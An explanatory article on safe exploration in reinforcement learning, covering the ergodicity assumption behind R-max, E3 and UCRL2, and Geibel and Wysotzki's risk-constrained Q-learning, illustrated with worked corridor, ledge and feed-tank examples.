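# Error states, ergodicity and the safe return of exploring agents

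## Trial-and-error learning and the assumption that mistakes can be undone

Safe exploration is a problem in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. An agent that doesn't know its surroundings has to try actions whose effects it cannot foresee, and some of those effects may be permanent, such as a helicopter crashing or a rover getting stuck in a crater. To limit such accidents during learning, some researchers marked certain states as errors and kept the probability of entering them low. Others required that the agent stay able to return to where it started, or gave it a fallback controller or a region known to be safe. An older body of theory did not need these safeguards because it assumed that the agent could recover from any mistake.

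### States, actions and a pit

The usual model is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each step the agent is in some state and picks an action. It then receives a reward and moves to a next state, and the chances of each next state depend only on the current state and the action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, in the simplest case one fixed action per state. Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, use the two standard ways of scoring a policy. The discounted return is the expected value of

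R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, so that later rewards count for less. The undiscounted return is the expected average reward per step over a long run.

A robot can move left or right along a corridor of four squares. From left to right, the squares are a pit, the start, a middle square and a charging dock. The robot's moves never fail, and moving right at the dock leaves it where it is. Every step at the dock gives a reward of 1, and every other step gives 0. The pit is an absorbing state, meaning that no action leaves it. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the policy "always right" has a value of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 at the dock, 9 on the middle square and 8.1 at the start. The pit has a value of 0 under any policy.

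The robot knows none of these values to begin with. Q-learning, which Watkins introduced in 1989, is a way to find them without drawing a map. The robot keeps a table with a number Q(s, a) for each state s and action a, its estimate of the discounted return from taking a in s and acting as well as possible afterwards. When a move earns reward r and ends in state s′, the robot corrects the entry:

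Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′, and α is the learning rate. If α = 0.5 and the table starts at zero, the robot's first move right at the dock raises the entry for that move to 0.5, and the second raises it to 0.975. When the robot next steps from the middle square onto the dock, the entry for that step rises from 0 to about 0.44. The value of the dock spreads backwards in this way, one square at a time.

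The course notes *Q-Learning* give two conditions under which the table converges to the true values. The learning rates must shrink slowly enough that their sum is infinite, but fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite. The agent must also try every action in every state infinitely often.

### Exploration bonuses and R-max

As Kearns and Singh point out, the convergence result leaves open how the agent should explore. A robot that has found the dock could stay there. But the untried move left from the start might lead to a second dock with a reward of 2, and the robot can only find out by trying it. An agent may never find the best behaviour if it explores too little, but exploring more than it needs to delays the reward.

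One remedy is to act at random now and then. Another is the exploration bonus, extra reward for little-known actions, which steers ordinary planning towards them. Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002), in *R-max*, gave a particularly simple version. They wrote it for games against an adversary, of which an MDP is the special case where the adversary has only one action. The designer supplies the number of states and actions, a planning length T and an upper bound Rmax on the reward. The algorithm then works as follows:

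1. Build a model of the world with one extra, fictitious state. In this model every action in every state pays Rmax and leads to the fictitious state, which pays Rmax for ever.
2. Compute the policy that earns the most over T steps in the model, and follow it.
3. Record the reward and the next state whenever the agent tries an action. After enough trials, mark that pair of state and action as known and put the observed frequencies into the model.
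4. Compute a new policy and repeat.

In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) restate the method as a bonus equal to the largest expected reward, which the planner adds to every transition the agent does not yet know well enough.

Suppose for now that the pit has a ramp, so that moving right from it leads back to the start. Let Rmax be 2 and T be 10, and let a single trial make an action known, which is enough when moves never vary. At the start, the model values both moves at 20 points over ten steps. Say the robot goes right twice to reach the dock, then tries right again there. It now knows that staying at the dock would earn 10 points in ten steps. Moving left from the dock is untried and still valued at 20, so the robot leaves. It goes left from the middle square for the same reason and is back at the start after five moves. From there it knows a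 route to the dock worth 8 points over the next ten steps, but the untried move left is valued at 20, so its sixth move takes it into the pit. It tries left there and hits the wall, then tries right and climbs out. After eight moves it has tried all eight pairs of state and action once and its model is correct, so it walks to the dock and stays. It earns six fewer points in all than a robot that knew the corridor from the outset.

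When the outcomes of actions are random, the agent learns much less from one trial. The number of trials that Brafman and Tennenholtz's proof requires grows with (4NT·Rmax/ε)³, where N is the number of states and ε the permitted error. In a four-state world with T = 10, Rmax = 2 and a generous permitted error of 0.3, that makes about 1.2 billion trials of each action. Such results are valuable because they show how the number of trials grows with the size of the problem. Kearns and Singh say their own similar bounds are far too large to establish practical relevance.

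### What "ergodic" means

Entering the pit did the robot no lasting harm because it could climb out. Researchers who study exploration use "ergodicity" for the general assumption that mistakes can be undone, though the word has several other meanings.

In probability theory, "ergodic" describes a Markov chain, the random process that results when an agent sticks to one policy. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) defines a chain as ergodic if it can get from any state to any other and does not run in a fixed cycle. Similarly, the textbook definition of an ergodic MDP requires that the agent keep returning to every state, whatever fixed policy it follows. The corridor does not meet this definition even with the ramp, because a robot that always moves right never returns to the start.

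Exploration needs a much weaker condition. Moldovan and Abbeel call an MDP ergodic if, for any two states, some policy leads from the first to the second with probability 1. They describe this informally as "any mistake can be forgiven eventually". A given policy may never return, so long as the agent could switch to one that does. The usual term for this property in MDP theory is "communicating", and the corridor with the ramp has it. Later work on safe exploration kept the looser usage. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016), for example, describes ergodic policies as those that let the agent recover from any state it visits.

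The two usages of "ergodic" lead to statements that seem to conflict. Moldovan and Abbeel write that most exploration guarantees rely on ergodicity, while *Active Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2019) notes that one large family of guarantees does not need it. The second statement makes sense if "ergodic" is meant in the textbook sense, because those guarantees do assume a communicating MDP.

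Kearns and Singh call a policy ergodic if the share of time it spends in each state settles to well-defined values. They first treat MDPs in which every policy is ergodic, known as unichain MDPs. A unichain MDP can still contain a trap. If the robot's wheels slipped occasionally on every square and sent it into a pit without a ramp, the robot would end up there under every policy, so the corridor would be unichain.

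Baumann and colleagues focus on rewards. They call a reward process ergodic if one agent's average over a long life equals the average over many agents at one moment. Their example of a non-ergodic process is a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses 1 per time step. The direct route takes 10 steps and carries a 1% risk that someone in the crowd destroys the robot, while a safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route averages about 89 points per trip, compared with 80 for the safe route. But a robot that always takes the direct route makes an average of 99 deliveries before it is destroyed, for a total of about 8,900 points. A robot on the safe route passes that total on its 112th trip and keeps earning.

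### The case for the assumption

If an agent can always return to where it was before a mistake, it loses only time. Kearns and Singh observe that a learner judged on its average reward can recover from its "youthful mistakes", since a poor start matters less the longer the run. They proved this for E³ (Explicit Explore or Exploit), which, according to Brafman and Tennenholtz, was the first algorithm for learning in MDPs with a proof of near-optimal performance in polynomial time.

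E³ sorts states into known and unknown. In an unknown state, the agent takes the action it has tried least often there, until its statistics for that state are good enough. It keeps a model of the known states, in which a single absorbing state represents all the others. Whenever it reaches a known state, it computes the policy that earns the most within the known states and the policy most likely to leave them within T steps. It follows the first policy if that policy is close to optimal, and the second otherwise.

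One of the two always works, because the best policy for the whole world either collects nearly all its reward within the known part or leaves the known part with appreciable probability. In the first case the agent can match that policy within the known part, and in the second it can leave too and learn something. Since there are only N states to get to know, the exploring phases must end. The total number of steps is polynomial in N, T, 1/ε and the other parameters, where T is the time the best policy itself needs before its average reward comes within ε of its long-run value. R-max has a guarantee of the same kind, but its agent follows an optimistic model, which leads it to explore or exploit without explicitly choosing between them.

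*Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Jaksch, Ortner and Auer, 2010) later gave a more direct measure of the consequences of mistakes, the diameter D of an MDP. The fastest policy for getting from one state to another takes some average number of steps, and D is the largest of these averages over all pairs of states. An exploring agent may stray into a bad area, and D is an upper limit on the average number of steps it needs to get out. The corridor with the ramp has a diameter of 3, the distance from the pit to the dock.

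Jaksch and colleagues measure regret, the reward that a learner misses compared with an optimal policy while it is still learning. For rewards between 0 and 1, the regret of their algorithm UCRL2 after n steps is, with probability at least 1 − p, no more than

34 · D · S · √( A · n · log(n/p) )

with S states and A actions. Because n stands under a root, the loss per step tends to zero. In the ramp corridor with p = 0.05, the bound allows a loss of about 0.27 points per step after a hundred million steps and 0.03 after ten billion. These are worst-case figures, and a real run in so small a world would do far better. But some dependence on D is unavoidable. The same authors prove that for any algorithm there are MDPs on which its expected regret is at least 0.015 · √(DSAn), once the problem is large enough.

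The assumption also makes it fair to judge a learner against the best achievable average reward, which in a communicating MDP is the same from every starting state. Without the assumption, one early move can determine what is achievable, and a learner with no prior knowledge cannot tell a fatal move from a harmless one before trying it. Brafman and Tennenholtz make this argument explicitly. They do not restrict their theorem to worlds where every state remains reachable, but they consider it interesting mainly in those worlds.

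### One move that cannot be reversed

If the ramp is removed, the first six moves of the R-max run stay the same, because nothing the robot has seen up to then differs. On the sixth, it leaves a known route to the dock for an expected 20 points and drops into the pit. There it tries left and right, learns that both leave it where it is, and ends up with a complete and correct model of the corridor. It earned 2 points on the way and cannot earn any more. If the theory's requirement of many trials had applied, the fatal move would have stayed "unknown" forever, because the robot cannot make it a second time.

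The R-max theorem still holds in this case. Brafman and Tennenholtz define the value of a policy as its value from the worst starting state. In the corridor that state is the pit, where every policy earns 0, so the theorem guarantees the robot only an average close to 0. Kearns and Singh use the same definition when they extend E³ beyond unichain MDPs. In the discounted case they require only that the agent finish with a policy that is near-optimal from its current state, and in the pit every policy meets that requirement. The diameter becomes infinite, so the regret bound no longer limits the regret.

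Q-learning does no better. Its convergence theorem requires the robot to move left from the start infinitely often, but the robot can do so only once because it falls into the pit and can't get out. Random exploration is dangerous even after the robot has learned the best policy. If it follows that policy but picks a move at random one step in ten, it will eventually fall into the pit, on average 7,620 steps after leaving the start.

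Moldovan and Abbeel start from the objection that almost all exploration techniques presume ergodicity, which authors present as a "harmless technical assumption" although it rarely holds in interesting practical problems. They argue that most physical systems would break before they had explored reasonably well. A robot helicopter cannot recover on its own after a crash, and a careful skier stays out of a valley that has no lift. In an earlier workshop paper of the same title, Moldovan and Abbeel ran a version of R-max on a grid with cliffs that the agent could descend but not climb, and the agent got stuck.

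The complaint is slightly unfair to Brafman and Tennenholtz, who discuss the irreversible first move at some length. It fits Kearns and Singh better. They extend their results to MDPs with traps by changing the standard against which performance is measured. They call this change "small and necessary", but in the corridor it lowers the target from 1 point per step to 0. Moldovan and Abbeel also say that the guarantees "cease to hold" without ergodicity, which is too strong for the algorithms in these two papers. Their guarantees still hold, but they no longer provide any information about the reward the robot could have had.

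Much of reinforcement learning relies on artificial ways to undo mistakes. A simulator can put the agent back at the start after any disaster, and in a laboratory a person can lift a robot out of a pit. Kearns and Singh mention a formal version from the 1990s, in which Fiechter gave his agent a "reset" button that could return it to a starting state at any time.

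## Risk as the probability of reaching an error state

When an agent cannot be reset, a designer can list the states it must not enter and limit the probability that it ever enters one. Geibel (2001), in *Reinforcement Learning with Bounded Risk*, proposed this for MDPs and called these states fatal states. He defined risk as the probability of entering a fatal state, and looked for the best policy whose risk stays below a limit set by the user. Geibel and Wysotzki (2005), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, renamed them error states and applied the idea to a feed tank in a chemical process.

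Geibel and Wysotzki's motivating case is a chemical plant that may explode if its temperature or pressure exceeds some threshold. The return is the plant's yield. A designer could subtract a penalty for explosions from the yield, but Geibel and Wysotzki consider this inappropriate when human lives are at stake. Any such penalty measures lives and product in the same units, so a large enough rise in yield would justify a higher chance of killing someone. The operator also wouldn't know how likely an explosion is under the resulting policy. Limiting the probability of an explosion avoids both problems. If the limit is 1 in 1,000, any policy with a higher chance of explosion is rejected regardless of its yield.

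Someone still has to choose the limit by judging how much danger to people is acceptable. Geibel and Wysotzki don't claim to remove the need for this judgement. They argue that error states generally can't be avoided completely, so a designer who insisted on zero risk might find no acceptable policy.

### Variance, worst cases and exponential utility

Most earlier work on risk in reinforcement learning dealt with the spread of the return. The same policy can produce a higher return on some runs than on others by chance, and a cautious designer may accept a slightly lower average return if it varies less. One criterion, from portfolio theory, is the expected return minus a multiple of its variance.

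Heger (1994), in *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, went further and ignored the average. He warned that relying on the expected value can lead to bad decisions, and devised a counterpart to Q-learning that finds the policy with the best worst case. Such an agent treats a one-in-a-billion accident as certain. According to *Replay For Safety* (2021), later work found the criterion so pessimistic in some situations that it could do more harm than good. Heger also proposed a milder version that ignores bad outcomes whose probability is below some level α.

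Exponential utility covers the range between the average and the worst case. *Policy Gradients with Variance Related Risk Criteria* (2012) traces its use in MDPs to Howard and Matheson in 1972. Instead of the expected return E(R), the agent maximises

U = (1/β) · log E( e^(βR) )

where a negative β penalises spread and a positive β favours it. Consider a policy that returns 0 or 20 with equal probability. Its expected return is 10. With β = −0.1, the formula values it at about 5.7, and with β = −1 at about 0.7. As β falls further, the value approaches the worst case of 0.

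The difficulty is in choosing β, since few people have an intuition for the exponent. Mihatsch and Neuneier (2002), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, also complained that there was no obvious way to learn with exponential utility unless the agent had a model of its environment. Researchers were still studying the convergence of such algorithms in *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility* (2026).

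Mihatsch and Neuneier changed the learning rule instead. They transformed the temporal difference error, which Q-learning uses to correct its table, so that outcomes worse than expected could count for more than outcomes better than expected. A parameter κ between −1 and 1 sets the relative weight of the two. At κ = 0 the agent is indifferent to risk, and as κ approaches 1 it behaves increasingly like Heger's worst-case agent. Geibel and Wysotzki object that the effect of κ on the value of a policy cannot be stated explicitly.

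### How a steady policy can lead to disaster

All these criteria judge a policy by its returns alone. To see what they can miss, picture a robot on a ledge, with a pit on one side and a charging dock on the other. Reaching the dock earns 1 point and ends the run. Falling into the pit earns nothing and also ends the run. The discount factor is again 0.9. On each step the robot can do one of three things:

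- Creep, which takes it to the dock with probability 0.19 and into the pit with probability 0.01, and otherwise leaves it on the ledge.
- Dash, which takes it to the dock with probability 0.85 and into the pit with probability 0.15.
- Drive straight into the pit.

| Policy | Expected return | Variance | Worst return | Probability of the pit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always creep | 0.679 | 0.079 | 0 | 0.05 |
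| Dash | 0.850 | 0.128 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Drive into the pit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Driving into the pit has zero variance, the lowest of the three. The worst return is 0 for all three, so a worst-case criterion gives no reason to prefer creeping to driving into the pit. Geibel and Wysotzki found the same pattern in a small grid world with error states along two sides. All policies there had the same worst outcome, and a policy that headed for the error states as fast as possible had no higher variance than one that headed for the goals.

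The feed tank is a better test of variance than the pit because its dangerous policy also has the highest expected return. With the pit, an advocate of variance could reply that nobody minimises variance alone and that the expected return already rules out the pit. In the feed tank problem, an agent sets the outflow of a tank over 16 time steps while the inflow varies at random. The plant downstream works best at an outflow of 0.8, so the return is minus the sum of the squared deviations from 0.8. The tank level must stay between 0.25 and 0.75.

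A policy that always chooses 0.8 has a return of exactly 0 on every run, so its variance is zero, and no policy can have a better average or a better worst case. But with average inflows the level climbs from 0.4 to 0.74 by the fourth step, just under the upper limit. With the inflow distribution Geibel and Wysotzki used, the level is above the limit at that step in about 30% of runs. They tried Mihatsch and Neuneier's algorithm on the tank with κ ranging from risk-seeking to risk-averse, and κ made no difference to what it learned. Downside risk, a measure from finance based on returns below some target, would not help either, since the return is always the best possible.

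This result depends on a reward that is unaffected by the tank level. If the designer added a penalty for every overflow, the variance and the worst case would change, and the older criteria could then take overflows into account. But the designer would have to choose the size of the penalty, which is what Geibel and Wysotzki wanted to avoid in the case of the exploding plant. Their experiment shows that the older criteria address a different problem, not that they are mistaken.

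### Defining risk and proving that it is a value function

Let Φ be the set of error states and Γ a separate set of harmless terminal states, such as a goal. The agent's control ends when it enters either set. The risk of a state x under a policy is

ρ(x) = P( some xᵢ is in Φ | x₀ = x )

where x₀, x₁, x₂, … are the states the agent passes through. The risk is 1 if x is itself an error state and 0 if x is in Γ. Everywhere else it depends on the policy.

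The designer decides what counts as an error state. Geibel and Wysotzki require only that entering the state be undesirable or dangerous. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) adapts their definition so that an error state ends the run "with damage or injury to the agent, the learning system or any external entities".

A probability is not yet something that an agent can learn by the methods of reinforcement learning, which estimate expected sums of rewards or costs. Geibel and Wysotzki therefore prove that risk is such a sum. The proof takes four steps:

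1. Add an artificial absorbing state η. Whenever the agent has reached a state in Φ or Γ, its next step takes it to η, where it stays.
2. Charge a cost r̄ of 1 for a step from an error state to η, and 0 for every other step.
3. Add up the costs of a single run. If the run enters an error state, the next step costs 1 and everything after it is free, so the total is exactly 1. If the run never enters an error state, the total is 0, even if the run goes on for ever.
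4. Since the total is always 0 or 1, its expected value is 1 · P(total = 1) + 0 · P(total = 0), which is the probability of entering an error state.

In symbols,

ρ(x) = E( r̄₀ + r̄₁ + r̄₂ + … | x₀ = x )

The agent incurs the cost when it leaves the error state rather than when it enters, so the formula also gives the right answer for a run that begins in an error state. The sum has no discount factor, because a discount would make a late error count for less than an early one. Geibel's formulation discounts a policy's value but not its risk, and this mismatch affects the form of the best policy.

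Like any value function, risk obeys an equation that links each state to its successors:

ρ(x) = Σ p(x′) · [ r̄ + ρ(x′) ]

The sum runs over the possible next states x′, and p(x′) is the probability of each under the action the policy takes. If the policy is randomised, one also averages over its actions.

The ledge, the pit and the dock make a three-state example. The pit is in Φ and has a risk of 1, and the dock is in Γ and has a risk of 0. For a robot that always creeps, the equation for the ledge is

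ρ = 0.19 · 0 + 0.01 · 1 + 0.80 · ρ

so 0.20ρ = 0.01 and ρ = 0.05. Adding the costs directly gives the same answer. The robot falls on its first step with probability 0.01, on its second with probability 0.8 · 0.01, on its third with probability 0.8² · 0.01, and these terms add up to 0.05. Each creeping step looks very safe, but the robot needs five of them on average. For the dash the equation has no loop, and the risk is 0.15.

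### The best policy under a limit

With risk in this form, the designer's wish becomes a constrained MDP, in which the agent maximises one expected total while holding another to a limit:

maximise the average of V(x) over the starting states

subject to ρ(x) ≤ ω for every starting state x that matters

Here V is the ordinary value and ω, between 0 and 1, is the highest risk that the designer accepts. A policy that meets the condition is called feasible. The agent chooses among feasible policies by value alone, so it doesn't have to minimize risk. If ω is too low, no policy is feasible. On the ledge, every policy has a risk of at least 0.05, so none would meet a limit of 0.02.

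Limits on expected costs were already common in the theory of MDPs, but in general they do little to limit probabilities. Suppose a plane carries 100 litres of fuel and uses 80 on two flights out of three and 110 on the third. Its expected consumption is 90 litres, which is within the limit, but it runs out of fuel on one flight in three. *Bounding the Probability of Resource Constraint Violations in Multi-Agent MDPs* (De Nijs, Walraven and colleagues, 2017) makes this point about planning methods that keep to a resource limit only in expectation. *Approximate Probabilistic Constraints and Risk-Sensitive Optimization Criteria in Markov Decision Processes* (Dolgov and Durfee, 2004) shows how to bound the probability itself, but this requires solving a much larger optimisation problem. Geibel and Wysotzki avoid the difficulty because their total cost is always 0 or 1, so a limit on its expected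 value is a limit on the probability that it is 1.

An ordinary MDP always has a best policy that takes one fixed action in each state. With a limit on risk this is no longer true. If the robot on the ledge faces a limit of ω = 0.1, creeping is feasible and dashing is not, but some mixtures of the two do better than creeping:

| Policy | Value | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Always creep | 0.679 | 0.050 |
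| Creep four times, then dash if still on the ledge | 0.725 | 0.091 |
| On every step, dash with probability 1/6, otherwise creep | 0.750 | 0.100 |
| Toss a fair coin once, then either dash at once or creep for good | 0.764 | 0.100 |

No policy does better here than the single coin toss. Compared with creeping, a dash adds 0.1 to the risk, whichever step it happens on. It adds about 0.171 to the value on the first step, but because of the discount it adds only 0.9 times as much on the second and 0.81 times as much on the third. The robot should therefore use its whole risk allowance on the first step. The allowance covers only half the risk of a dash, so the robot has to dash with probability one half. This makes the best policy randomised, and it changes over time because the robot tosses the coin only on the first step.

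If the designer discounted risk at the same rate as reward, waiting would reduce both by the same factor, so the agent would have no reason to hurry. This agrees with theorems by Feinberg and Shwartz, which Geibel and Wysotzki cite. When both totals have the same discount factor and the starting state is fixed, some optimal policy stays the same over time and randomises in at most one state. When the factors differ and both are below 1, there is an optimal policy that may vary over time and randomise up to a certain step, after which it takes a fixed action in each state.

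The best policy can also depend on where the run began. The robot might, for example, start in a hall that leads directly to the dock half the time and to the ledge the other half. If it plans to dash whenever it meets the ledge, its risk from the hall is 0.075, which is allowed. A robot that starts on the ledge with the same plan has a risk of 0.15. So under the same limit, a robot that reached the ledge from the hall may dash, while one that started on the ledge must creep. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a similar effect for risk-sensitive criteria in general, where part of an optimal policy may not be optimal by itself. Ordinary planning methods rely on each part being optimal, because they build the best policy for a long run from the best policies for its later stages.

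Geibel and Wysotzki consider only policies with one fixed action per state, for efficiency and to make the agent's behaviour predictable. In the ledge example, this restriction lowers the value from 0.764 to 0.679, but it can be defended. The robot that tosses a coin has a risk of 0.1 only until the coin lands. If the coin then tells it to dash, it knowingly makes a move with a risk of 0.15, and the coin toss would hardly justify that risk to a person standing in the pit.

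### What becomes irreversible

In this account, error states are irreversible because they are terminal. Once the plant has exploded, the agent can take no further action, so no later success can lower the total cost of the run.

The equation for risk then assigns risk to the states that lead to an error. If the designer has marked only the crash as an error, a plane with ten minutes of fuel that is twenty minutes from the nearest runway is not yet in an error state. But every policy leads from this state to the crash, so its risk is 1 under all of them. The state before it, in which the pilot could still have turned back, has a risk of 1 under some policies and a lower risk under others. The point of no return follows from the marked errors and the transition probabilities, so the designer doesn't have to find it in advance.

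Under the same equation, a one-way step that takes an agent out of a region forever does not increase risk if no error state lies ahead. Even a trap has a risk of 0 if nobody has marked it as an error.

Because the definition does not discount later errors, it is severe for tasks without an end. Any policy with the same small chance of an accident on every step has a risk of 1 if it runs forever, so it fails every limit below 1. For example, if the pit in the previous section's corridor is an error state, the robot that moves at random one step in ten has a risk of 1, although it lasts for thousands of steps on average. A chemical plant that runs for decades is much closer to this case than a 16-step tank problem is.

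For long or continuing tasks, Geibel and Wysotzki suggest a discounted risk that gives more weight to errors in the near future. A discount factor of 0.9 can represent a 10% chance at each step that the run ends for an unrelated reason. The discounted risk is never higher than the true risk and is often lower. For the creeping robot, it is about 0.032 instead of 0.05.

### Safety as reaching a goal, and limits in a known model

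Researchers in planning had already judged plans by their probability of success. Kushmerick, Hanks and Weld (1994), in *An Algorithm for Probabilistic Planning*, required a plan's probability of success to exceed a threshold instead of requiring that the plan provably reach its goal. Fulkerson, Littman and Keim sketched a constrained version in 1998. As Geibel and Wysotzki describe it, they defined safety as the probability of reaching a goal state and looked for the lowest-cost plan that was safe enough.

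If every run ends either in a goal or in an error, safety is 1 minus risk. This no longer holds when a run can end in some other way. Suppose a dash takes the robot to the dock with probability 0.85, into the pit with probability 0.10 and into soft sand, where it gets stuck, with probability 0.05. If only the pit is an error state, the risk is 0.10 but the safety is 0.85, not 0.90. Fulkerson and colleagues would count the stranded robot as a failure, while Geibel and Wysotzki would do so only if the designer had marked the sand as an error state. However, Geibel and Wysotzki's definition also works for a plant that is meant to keep running and has no goal to reach.

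Dolgov and Durfee (2003), in *Approximating Optimal Policies for Agents with Limited Execution Resources*, came even closer to Geibel's notion of risk. They limit the probability that an agent exceeds its resources, as when a plane runs out of fuel in midair and crashes. Their method gives up some reward for precise guarantees about that probability. According to Geibel and Wysotzki, the method uses linear programming, which requires a finite MDP whose transition probabilities are known beforehand, and it is hard to extend to continuous quantities such as a tank level.

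Geibel and Wysotzki do not need a known model. Their agent estimates value and risk from simulated or real runs, and with neural networks it can handle continuous states. However, they have no guarantee in advance about the policy it will learn and can only measure that policy's risk afterwards. The limit ω applies to the finished policy, not to the runs from which the agent learns, so an agent that learned its risks in a real plant could cause explosions while learning. In their survey of safe reinforcement learning, García and Fernández (2015) accordingly list the approach among those that change what the agent optimises rather than how it explores.

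## Learning under a risk limit: the algorithm of Geibel and Wysotzki and its tests

Ordinary Q-learning keeps one table, because it judges an action by its return alone. Geibel and Wysotzki give their agent two. The entry Q(x, u) is the usual estimate of the return after taking action u in state x, and Q̄(x, u) estimates the risk. To choose an action, the agent combines the two:

Qξ(x, u) = ξ · Q(x, u) − Q̄(x, u)

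The weight ξ is zero or positive. At ξ = 0 only the risk matters, and the return counts for more as ξ grows. The agent starts at ξ = 0 and raises it as long as its policy stays within the risk limit ω. Geibel had already used an adjustable weight of this kind in 2001.

### Two tables and one weight

For a fixed ξ, the agent learns much as in Q-learning. It takes action u in state x, receives a reward r and the risk cost r̄ from the previous section, and arrives in state x′. The agent then does two things:

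1. It finds the action u* with the highest Qξ in x′. If two actions tie, it takes the one with the higher Q.
2. It corrects both tables, using u* in each:

Q(x, u) ← (1 − α) · Q(x, u) + α · [ r + γ · Q(x′, u*) ]

Q̄(x, u) ← (1 − α) · Q̄(x, u) + α · [ r̄ + Q̄(x′, u*) ]

Both lines use the same u*, so the two tables describe the same policy. If each table used its own best action, Q would describe the most profitable policy and Q̄ the safest one, and a single policy with both that return and that risk might not exist.

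The user chooses the risk limit ω, and an outer loop around this procedure searches for ξ. The agent starts with ξ = 0 and learns a policy of approximately minimum risk. If the risk of that policy exceeds ω in a starting state that matters, the problem has no solution. Otherwise the agent raises ξ by a small amount, sets the learning rate α back to 1 and continues learning from the old tables until its policy is stable again. It repeats this until the risk in some state exceeds ω, then keeps the best policy it found within the limit.

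On the ledge of the previous section, the robot creeps at ξ = 0 because creeping has the lower risk. Creeping and dashing score the same when ξ · (0.850 − 0.679) = 0.15 − 0.05, which gives ξ ≈ 0.58. Above that weight the robot dashes. The search therefore ends with creeping if the risk limit is 0.1 and with dashing if it is 0.2.

### Convergence and oscillation

If return and risk have the same discount factor, Qξ is the return in an MDP whose reward is ξr − r̄. The usual theory of Q-learning then applies, and in a finite MDP the agent converges to a policy that is optimal for the given ξ. When the common factor is 1, convergence also requires either that every policy is certain to end its runs, or that at least one is and those that are not have infinite cost. The feed tank meets this condition because every run ends after at most 16 steps.

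The guarantees are weaker when the agent discounts the return but not the risk, as the definition of risk suggests it should. Geibel and Wysotzki then only conjecture that learning converges, and only if the agent can never revisit a state within a run. Even then, the resulting policy may not be the best one for its ξ. If the agent can revisit states, learning may oscillate.

To see why, suppose the ledge also has a ladder to a weak charger, which gives 0.5 points, carries no risk and ends the run. The discount factor is 0.9 and ξ is 0.25.

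| Plan | Value | Risk | ξ · value − risk | The same with discounted risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creep for good | 0.679 | 0.05 | 0.1196 | 0.1375 |
| Climb the ladder at once | 0.500 | 0 | 0.1250 | 0.1250 |
| Creep once, then climb | 0.550 | 0.01 | 0.1275 | 0.1285 |

If the robot's current policy is to creep, climbing looks better (0.1250 against 0.1196), so it switches to climbing. But if it will climb on the next step, creeping now is better (0.1275 against 0.1250), so it switches back. The cause is again the mismatch in discounting, since waiting reduces the return from a creep but not its risk. The robot therefore always prefers to creep now and climb later, which is impossible under a policy with one fixed action for the ledge.

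Discounting the risk removes the conflict, because creeping is then better than climbing whatever the robot plans to do next, as the last column shows. Geibel and Wysotzki suggest using the discounted risk for learning and the true risk only for deciding when to stop raising ξ, which requires the agent to keep a third table. In their preliminary experiments without this remedy, learning sometimes oscillated, but mostly between sensible policies. For continuous states they replace the tables with neural networks and can guarantee nothing, which is equally true of Q-learning with neural networks.

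### The penalty that the weight amounts to

Although Geibel and Wysotzki object to penalties for errors, their own criterion is very close to one. Dividing ξV − ρ by ξ does not change which policy scores highest, and the result is

V(x) − (1/ξ) · ρ(x)

This is the return minus a penalty of 1/ξ for each run that ends in an error. Geibel and Wysotzki point out that when return and risk have the same discount factor, the optimal policies are those of an ordinary agent that loses 1/ξ points on entering an error state. (Strictly, the penalty comes one step later, which matters only if the discount factor is below 1.) The algorithm starts at ξ = 0, where the penalty is infinite, and lowers the penalty by raising ξ. So it searches for the lowest penalty that keeps the risk within ω.

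This answers their complaint that a penalty leaves the risk unknown, because the agent estimates the risk separately and adjusts the penalty to it. But a designer could get the same result with ordinary Q-learning by trying a series of penalties and counting the errors under each. Their objection to weighing human lives against product also loses some force, because the finished agent still trades errors against yield, at a rate of 1/ξ. The designer now sets a limit on the risk and the rate follows from it, instead of the other way round. I would count that as an advantage only where people find it easier to agree on a probability of error than on a penalty for it, as they probably do when the error is an exploding plant.

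The equivalence fails when only the return is discounted, because an undiscounted risk then corresponds to a penalty that grows by a factor of 1/γ with every step, rather than to a fixed penalty.

In *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, García and Fernández group Geibel and Wysotzki's algorithm with criteria that subtract a multiple of the variance from the return. They object that methods which transform the values in this way no longer track the true long-term return of an action. The objection hardly applies to this algorithm, which keeps the untransformed return in a separate table.

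A more serious weakness is that some good policies are not optimal under any penalty. Suppose the robot on the ledge can also jog, which takes it to the dock with probability 0.75, into the pit with probability 0.10, and otherwise into soft sand, which the designer has not marked as an error. With a limit of 0.1, jogging is feasible and is worth 0.75, more than creeping. But jogging scores higher than creeping only if ξ is above 0.7, and higher than dashing only if ξ is below 0.5. As ξ rises, the highest-scoring option changes directly from creeping to dashing, and the search ends with creeping. Geibel and Wysotzki concede that their policies are generally suboptimal for the constrained problem, and suspect that a weight that varies from state to state would do better.

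Geibel (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning for MDPs with Constraints*, tested how much this costs in practice. He extended the weighting to constraints on other costs, such as energy or time, and to limits on the probability that the total cost of a run exceeds a budget. He considered only problems with a common discount factor, on the grounds that applications with unequal factors are relatively rare and very difficult. On randomly generated MDPs with 2 to 50 states, he compared four methods:

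- linear programming, which needs a known model but can find randomised policies;
- the weighted sum of return and cost;
- ordinary Q-learning with the cost so far added to the state and a penalty for exceeding the budget;
- a recursive version of the constraint, which cuts off any surplus above a threshold.

The weighted sum performed nearly as well as linear programming. Geibel called this very surprising and attributed it to the linear programs rarely producing a randomised policy. Adding the cost to the state gave the worst results because it made the state space much larger. Geibel also noted that one can construct problems by hand in which linear programming does better. The ledge with its jog is one such problem.

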